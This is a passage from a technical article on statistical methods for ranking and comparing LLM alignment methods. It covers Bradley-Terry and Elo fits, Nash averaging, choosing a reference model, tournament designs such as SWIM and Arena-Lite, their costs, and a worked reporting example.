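The chain from player 2 to 4 to 5 to 3 puts player 3 about 644 points above player 2. Player 3 is rated higher because it almost always beats an easy opponent. Player 2 would beat that opponent just as often but never plays it. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but a milder version could arise on a leaderboard where one alignment method mostly faces weak models and another mostly faces strong ones.

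*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke et al., 2024) compared Bradley-Terry and win-rate rankings on two sets of human votes. In the first, which covered 11 models with 501 to 529 comparisons each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. In the second, from Chatbot Arena, models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons each, and the correlation was 0.91. The round-robin derivation predicts that the rankings will be nearly equal on the balanced data. On uneven data, the Bradley-Terry fit is usually the better choice because it adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents, which a raw win rate does not. How well it adjusts depends on how well the Bradley-Terry model fits the data.

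For Chatbot Arena, the fit seems close. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model there with a p-value of 0.001, though their standard test had not rejected it. With about 1.5 million votes, they could detect a very small departure. They also compared how well different systems predict the next vote, using a loss on which predicting a 50% chance every time scores 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607, a version with several numbers per model scored 0.6611, and using each pair's own past record scored 0.6619. The last two can represent cycles but predicted no better than Elo. These results come from human votes on varied prompts, so Bradley-Terry may fit a language-model judge's choices on a narrower benchmark less closely.

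### Removing a model or a few votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested how much a fitted leaderboard depends on its contents. Their main dataset has 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. When they removed the most influential model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 of the other 63 models changed rank and one moved ten places. Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was only 0.030 below a perfect match, which means about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs of models switched order, so most moves must have been small.

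If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, removing a competitor would change the other scores only through sampling error. The experiment doesn't separate that error from a real dependence on the pool of competitors. Comparing the observed change in scores with the change from deleting 6.2% of votes at random would help separate them.

The same study used an algorithm to search for the fewest votes that could change the leader, and reversing three or deleting five was enough. Similar numbers of random changes left the overall ranking almost unchanged, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied.

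On a leaderboard where some pairs of models are compared more often than others, a verdict between C and D can reverse the order of A and B, because A may be linked to B through C and D. This can't happen in a complete round robin, where that verdict doesn't count toward A's or B's average.

### Match order in online Elo

Because Elo updates ratings after each game, its scores depend on the order of the games, while a Bradley-Terry fit does not. Suppose two models start at 1400 with $k = 32$ and win one game each. If A wins first, A rises to 1416 and B falls to 1384. B's win is then a mild upset, worth 17.5 points, so B finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead.

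The effect doesn't disappear with more games. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, studied it by generating 1,000 results between two models, shuffling them, and recomputing the ratings for each order. In one of their settings A has a 55% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a true gap of 35 points. With $k = 32$, the rating gap fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points, so B is ahead about a third of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same 1,000 games has a standard error of about 11 points, and shuffling changes nothing. (These figures are approximate calculations from the update rule.)

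A smaller $k$ makes ratings fluctuate less but adjust more slowly. This trade-off suits models whose weights are fixed better than it suits chess players whose skill changes. Averaging the ratings over many shuffles also reduces the fluctuation. Gao and colleagues left online Elo out of their comparison because it depends on order, and there is little reason to use it when all the verdicts are available at once.

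### Correct order, wrong gaps

Even a judge that ranks models well can distort the gaps between their ratings. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge answers from 55 models on Chatbot Arena prompts, then compared the fitted ratings with ratings from human votes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.868 to 0.976, but the average error in the ratings was 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. The fitted ratings were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones.

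They attribute the error to recording every verdict as a plain win, loss or tie, which treats a score of 9 against 8 the same as 8 against 2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to calibrated win probabilities instead reduced the average error to 17.9 points, which is still about half the gap implied by a 55% win rate. A 30-point lead for a new alignment method on a judge's Elo scale therefore shouldn't be converted into a precise rate at which people would prefer that method.

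### Scores with more than one dimension

A single number per model cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a multidimensional Elo rating that can. In the version Tang and colleagues use, each model has two lists of numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and

$$P(i,j) = \sigma(u_i \cdot v_j - u_j \cdot v_i).$$

If each list has one entry and every $v$ equals 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Other values allow cycles. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are coordinates on a plane and three models are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each about 0.9 from the origin, then each model beats the next one around the triangle two-thirds of the time. This is the same Condorcet cycle as in the earlier example.

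A reader can compute any head-to-head win rate from multidimensional scores, but the scores no longer give a single ranking of the models. The extra parameters also require more data, and Tang and colleagues found that the simpler ratings predicted better in most of the sparse datasets they tried. For choosing between two alignment methods that have already been compared directly, the multidimensional score adds little to the win rate. It is more useful for estimating the results of comparisons that nobody has run.

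### Nash averaging

Duplicated competitors are a particular problem for average win rates. Suppose we add an exact copy of C to the same cycle, in which A, B and C all average 50%. B beats both copies and rises to 55.6%, A loses to both and falls to 44.4%, and C stays at 50%, so B leads only because C appears twice. Pools of alignment methods are prone to this because many of the models may be near-copies trained from one SFT checkpoint.

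Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* to be immune to such copies. The method solves the same game as Nash training, with the players limited to the models in the pool. The equilibrium is a set of weights on those models. If several equilibria exist, the method takes the most evenly spread one. Each model's score is its average result against that weighted mixture. In the cycle with two copies of C, the weights are one-third on A, one-third on B and one-sixth on each copy, and every model scores 50%, as before. (The idea is older than its use here: *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging rediscovered "maximal lotteries", a method from voting theory, and extended it to other kinds of payoff.)

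Multidimensional Elo lacks this protection. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), adding copies of a competitor can manipulate it.

Nash averaging is unaffected by copies, but it still depends on which models are in the pool. If one model beats every other, the equilibrium puts all the weight on it, and Nash averaging becomes an evaluation against a single reference, the strongest model in the pool. That kind of reference performed worst in the Arena-Hard experiment. In the pools with methods A and B, the strong model beats everything else, so B ranks above A however many weak models take part. Without the strong models, A beats all the rest, so it becomes the reference and ranks first. Adding one model can therefore reverse the order of two older methods.

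The scores can also be hard to interpret. All models with positive weight tie at 50%, so the method does not rank the top models, which are the ones people most want ranked. On Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues found that human performance tied with the best agents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, only three of ten teams received any weight, so the other seven had no influence on any team's score.

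Small changes in the data can also shift the weights abruptly. In a pool of only GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with the win rates reported by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gets all the weight if it beats GPT-4o 50.1% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus scores 28%. If that win rate is 49.9%, GPT-4o gets all the weight and Claude 3 Opus scores 32%.

The same procedure can weight prompts as well as models, so that including a task twice has no effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that this also prevents an evaluator from giving important tasks more weight, and that the result may depend on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. The objection is serious for chatbots, because if most users ask for help with code, a researcher may well want coding prompts to count for more. A plain average over a deliberately chosen set of prompts makes that weighting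 visible.

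## How should two or more alignment methods be compared?

The best design depends on the claim the evaluators want to make:

| Claim | Comparison to run |
|---|---|
| Method A is better than method B | A against B, head-to-head |
| Each method improves on the starting model | Each method against the SFT checkpoint |
| The methods rank in a certain order | Every pair if there are only two or three; otherwise a mid-ranked reference, several references or a tournament |

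The costs below are in match-ups. One match-up compares two models on every prompt in the benchmark.

### A is better than B

A head-to-head comparison takes one match-up, while a comparison through a reference takes two and is less sensitive. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a head-to-head test has an 80% chance of detecting that A wins 54.4% of the time. If the methods instead meet only through an evenly matched reference, A's true head-to-head win rate has to be 56.2% for the same chance of detection. If the reference beats both methods 90% of the time, it has to be 60.3%. (These figures assume the Bradley-Terry model and a one-sided 5% test.)

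Researchers who propose a new method can often get the older model's answers. The AlpacaEval leaderboard provides the answers of the models it lists, and Xu and colleagues reused those of 20 models, so they paid only for judging. A run costs up to $10 by AlpacaEval's figures, so adding a head-to-head comparison with a listed model costs little.

A head-to-head result compares two trained models, which may not represent their methods. The two DPO models in the experiment by Lu and colleagues were nearly two points apart against GPT-4, despite using the same algorithm. Comparing methods therefore requires several training runs of each. Three runs of A and three of B give nine match-ups.

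### Each method improves on the starting model

The SFT checkpoint is the right reference for testing whether each method improved on it. If A wins 85% of comparisons with the checkpoint and B wins 80%, both methods improved on it, according to this judge, but the five-point gap doesn't establish that A is better than B. In the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, RLHF had the highest win rate against the checkpoint, yet it lost about 60% of its direct comparisons with the best Nash-MD model.

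A paper that wants to make both claims needs only three match-ups: A against the checkpoint, B against the checkpoint, and A against B.

### A decision tree

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside reference where possible. Their decision tree has four steps:

1. If one model is the natural opponent for all the others, use it as the reference. When a paper compares a new training method with a similar existing one, for example, the newly trained model is the reference. Draw no conclusions about pairs that don't include it.
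2. If there is no natural opponent and there are at most three models, compare every pair. Three models make three match-ups, the same as comparing each with an outside reference.
3. With four or more models, decide whether a full ranking is necessary. A paper might propose a method, a cheaper version and an enhancement. It could compare the method with a standard baseline, the enhancement with the method, and the cheaper version with either or both. It would then report those win rates without giving each model an overall score.
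4. If a full ranking is necessary, use existing leaderboards to avoid the strongest and weakest models as the reference. Check the chosen reference on a small sample, and report its informativeness with the results.

The first step needs care when a paper introduces two new methods. If both modify DPO, using one of them as the reference leaves the other without a direct comparison with DPO. Using a DPO model as the reference would show whether each method improves on DPO, but not which of the two is better. Showing both requires all three match-ups.

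"Mid-ranked" in the last step means mid-ranked among the models under evaluation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a group of strong models needs a stronger reference. For several methods applied to one 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, another well-trained model of about that size would probably be a suitable reference, and a frontier model would be too strong.

### Testing a reference on ten prompts

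Running the full evaluation with every candidate reference would cost too much, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a small pilot could identify the uninformative ones. They randomly picked 10 prompts and between 3 and 22 models, then calculated the informativeness of all 22 references on that sample. They did this 30 times for each number of models. Informativeness in the pilots had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.97 with informativeness on the full benchmark, and the least informative references consistently ranked in the bottom three.

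With three models and ten prompts, the pilot takes 30 judgments per candidate reference. A single pilot is probably much less reliable than those correlations suggest, because the standard error of one reference's informativeness is roughly 11 percentage points, while the full-benchmark figures range only from 45.5% to 61.1%. A correlation near 0.9 would be surprising from a single pilot, but it is about what we would expect if the researchers averaged the 30 repeats first. The pilot estimates they report, which range from 42% to 65%, also look too close together to come from single pilots.

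A pilot of about 100 prompts would be safer. It would reduce the standard error to three or four points, enough to identify a reference like o3, which is more than 11 points below average. The pilot judgments for the chosen reference also count towards the full run.

Researchers can use the pilot to rule out bad references but not to find the best one, because informativeness barely predicts accuracy among the better references. They should choose the reference on informativeness alone, before looking at which method is ahead. Otherwise they might pick the one that favours their own method.

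### Using several references

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured the effect of adding references. They started with one random model as the reference, added others one at a time, and recalculated the Bradley-Terry ranking at each step, averaging over 40 random orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from a single random reference had a mean tau of 0.92 with the round-robin ranking, so about 9 of the 231 model pairs were in a different order. When the single reference was o3, the strongest model, tau was only 0.82.

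They conclude that adding references to a random one helps less than avoiding the strongest model. This follows from the arithmetic. Using all 22 models as references reproduces the round-robin ranking, so tau is 1. A random reference already has a tau of 0.92, so adding more can gain at most 0.08, which is less than the 0.10 gap between a random reference and o3. Tau would reach 1 even if the round robin ranked the models' quality incorrectly. The experiment therefore supports avoiding a very strong reference, but it doesn't show how much closer several references bring the ranking to the correct order.

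Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) used three reference models in *WildBench* because they consider single-reference evaluations "noisy and biased". The benchmark has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat, which Lin and colleagues chose because they perform at different levels. A clear win scores 1, a slight win 0.5, a tie 0, a slight loss -0.5 and a clear loss -1. The overall score is the average across all tasks and all three references.

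Among top models, this score had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena ratings, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. The three references may not be the reason for the higher correlation, because *WildBench* also uses different tasks, gives the judge a checklist for each task, and can turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

Averaging win rates over several references can hide the disagreements those references are meant to reveal. In the earlier example with coding and writing prompts, the steady method A leads the uneven method B by 20 points against the weak reference but trails by 11 and 14 points against the two strong ones. Averaged over all three, A scores 42.3% and B scores 43.8%, although A wins 52.2% of their direct comparisons. Researchers who use several references should therefore publish the result for each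 one.

### SWIM, a tournament with chosen opponents

A tournament can compare models directly without running every pair. Xu and colleagues designed one called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which borrows from binary search and from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. Put one randomly chosen model on the ranked list.
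2. Draw a new model at random from the rest. If the list has $s$ models, the new one will play $\max(1, \lceil \log_2 s \rceil)$ match-ups.
3. Choose its first opponent at random from the list. Judge the two models' answers to every prompt and recalculate the Bradley-Terry scores.
4. For each remaining match-up, choose the opponent whose score is closest to the new model's current score, leaving out those it has already met. Recalculate the scores each time.
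5. Add the new model to the list and return to step 2 until no models remain.

Suppose the list has eight models, so the new model plays three match-ups. Its first opponent has an Elo rating of 1500, and the new model wins 70% of comparisons, which puts its rating at about 1647. The closest remaining model, rated 1640, beats the new model in 55% of comparisons. The new model's rating falls to about 1625 (ignoring small changes in its opponents' ratings). Its last opponent is the remaining model with the closest rating to that.

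This procedure avoids most of the waste from lopsided match-ups, because after its first match-up each new model meets opponents near its own level. Xu and colleagues compared SWIM with the round robin on random subsets of their 20 models, with 2,000 trials for each subset size. Both methods agreed with Chatbot Arena almost equally well, and more closely than AlpacaEval, which uses a single reference model.

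That comparison did not control for length. Length control improved agreement with Chatbot Arena far more than the round robin did, so a team with a limited budget should deal with length bias before paying for more opponents.

Because SWIM's schedule is uneven, its ratings also depend on how well the Bradley-Terry model fits. Models join in random order, so a second tournament could produce a different schedule and slightly different ratings. SWIM favors close match-ups, so two similar methods will usually meet, but this isn't guaranteed. If the main question is whether A beats B, researchers should add that match-up themselves.

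### Arena-Lite and other tournaments

*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reference model with a single-elimination tournament for each prompt. The judge compares two models' answers at a time, and the model with the better answer advances. Each comparison eliminates one model, so a tournament of 20 models takes 19 comparisons per prompt. Using one of the 20 as the reference takes the same number, but in a tournament the models face varied opponents.

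Twenty models make 190 pairs, so those comparisons cover each pair on an average of one prompt in ten, or about 80 of 805. Strong models are compared with each other more often because they stay in the tournament longer. Even so, most of the evidence about any two methods comes from their comparisons with other models, so Arena-Lite is better suited to ranking many models than to deciding between two methods of similar quality.

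Knockout brackets can also favour uneven models. Suppose 16 models enter a knockout tournament on each prompt. A steady model has an even chance in every comparison, while an uneven model wins every comparison on half the prompts and loses every comparison on the rest. In a round robin, both would average 50%. In the knockouts, the steady model averages 0.94 wins and 0.94 losses per prompt. The uneven model gets four wins on each good prompt but only one loss on each bad one, because a loss ends its tournament. It therefore averages 2 wins and 0.5 losses per prompt, an 80% win rate. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results would put the uneven model about 240 Elo points ahead if their opponents were equally strong. Real models differ less than this, but the bias is in the same direction as that of a very strong reference.

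Tournaments save few pairings when there are few models. *DR-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on the web, ranks six models with a Swiss tournament. The recommended minimum is three rounds, but to reduce noise it uses four rounds of dynamic pairing after a random start. Four rounds of three pairings make 12, compared with 15 in a round robin. If the random start counts as a fifth round, the tournament also takes 15.

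Researchers have proposed other ways of scheduling comparisons. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* describes an algorithm that chooses pairs based on the uncertainty in the models' estimated abilities. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), the models under evaluation also judge each other. This avoids relying on a single judge, but if judges favour their own families' answers, the result could depend on how many models from each family take part.

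### What each design costs

The table gives the cost of ranking 20 models on 805 prompts. It assumes that the references are among the 20 models.

| Design | Match-ups | Judgments, one answer order | Judgments, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 19 | 15,295 | 30,590 |
| Arena-Lite | equivalent to 19 | 15,295 | 30,590 |
| Three references | 54 | 43,470 | 86,940 |
| SWIM | 65 | 52,325 | 104,650 |
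| Round robin | 190 | 152,950 | 305,900 |

The figure for SWIM is calculated from its published algorithm, in which the first two models to join the list need one match-up each, the next two need two, the next four need three, the next eight need four, and the last three need five. At $10 per match-up in one answer order, the cost ranges from $190 for a single reference to $1,900 for a round robin. Xu and colleagues judged each order twice, which doubles the last column again.

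Adding a twenty-first model takes one match-up with a single reference, three with three references, five with SWIM and 20 with a round robin.

### The case for a single reference

Using a single reference requires few comparisons and keeps published scores stable when new models join the leaderboard. In SWIM or a round robin, adding a model can change every rating and sometimes the order of two older models.

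Gao and colleagues also found that strong judges lose little accuracy when they use only one reference model. The table shows Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena for their 18 models on Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4-0314 as the single reference. The rankings use win-or-loss verdicts and Bradley-Terry scores.

| Judge | Round robin | One reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.843 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.817 | 0.765 |
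| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.686 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.582 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.595 | 0.603 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.569 | 0.472 |

For the three best judges, a single reference and a round robin differ by at most about four of the 153 model pairs, although the round robin takes nine times as many comparisons. Using a single reference loses seven or eight pairs with three of the weaker judges, but none with Mixtral. A single reference is therefore riskier with a weak judge.

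Gao and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of judgments, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell when they used fewer prompts and made more comparisons on each. If more good prompts are available, adding them is probably better than adding opponents, but this isn't possible on a fixed benchmark such as AlpacaEval.

However, these results come from models that differ widely in quality, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Vicuna 33B. When Gao and colleagues counted only pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, agreement with the human ranking dropped sharply for almost every combination of judge and evaluation design. They had already excluded pairs whose human ratings were too uncertain to rank, so noise in the votes can't easily explain the drop.

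In one example from Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o judged answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, and its tau was 0.25 lower for pairs whose Arena ratings differed by no more than about 40 points. With most of the designs they tried, GPT-4o's tau across all pairs was between 0.70 and 0.75, so a drop of that size would raise the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about one in seven to one in four. With a 40-point difference, the better model wins about 56% of human votes. Two alignment methods applied to the same checkpoint often differ by no more than this, and Gao and colleagues mention such comparisons as a common use of these benchmarks.

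The drop means that the good overall results for a single reference may not hold for two similar methods. It affects round robins too, so it isn't evidence that a round robin would solve the problem. Researchers need to compare similar methods directly on enough prompts, preferably with some human verdicts on the same answers.

### An example of how to report a comparison

Suppose a team wants to show that method A is better than method B. It compares them head-to-head on 805 prompts and also compares each with three references: their shared SFT checkpoint, a model of similar quality and a frontier model. The judge evaluates each pair of responses in both orders, and the team averages the two probabilities to decide whether to record a win or a loss. The numbers here are invented.

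| Reference | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's lead in points (95% interval) | Informative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 90.1% | 88.0% | 2.1 (−0.4 to 4.6) | 13.3% |
| Similar model | 54.0% | 49.1% | 5.0 (0.5 to 9.4) | 42.2% |
| Frontier model | 13.8% | 14.5% | −0.7 (−3.6 to 2.1) | 17.1% |

Head-to-head, A wins 434 of the 805 comparisons, or 53.9%, with a 95% interval of 50.5% to 57.4%.

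The intervals for A's lead are paired, meaning that they use both methods' verdicts on the same prompts. If only A beats the reference on $b$ prompts and only B beats it on $c$, the interval for $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

Against the similar model, only A wins on 190 prompts and only B wins on 150. A therefore leads by 40/805, or 5.0 points, and 340 of the 805 prompts distinguish A from B. Treating the two scores as independent would make the intervals too wide. Against the SFT checkpoint, for example, the margin of error would be 3.1 points instead of 2.5.

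B is slightly ahead when the reference is the frontier model, so the order doesn't hold against all three references. But that interval runs from −3.6 to 2.1, so either method could have a small lead. To show a real reversal, the team would need an interval entirely above zero against one reference and one entirely below zero against another. Only the similar model gives a clear result, and it has by far the most informative prompts.

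The team can report that A beat B head-to-head according to this judge, by a margin that could be very small. It should add that A also led against the similar model and that the other two references didn't separate the methods. It can say that both methods improved greatly on the SFT checkpoint. It shouldn't claim that A is closer to the frontier model than B, or that the ranking is the same for every reference.

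Readers also need the exact versions of the judge and references, the average length of each method's answers, and the number of training runs. If the ranking uses only wins and losses, they also need the share of informative prompts. The team should make the head-to-head result the main one before judging begins, so that it can't switch afterwards to whichever reference gives method A the largest lead.
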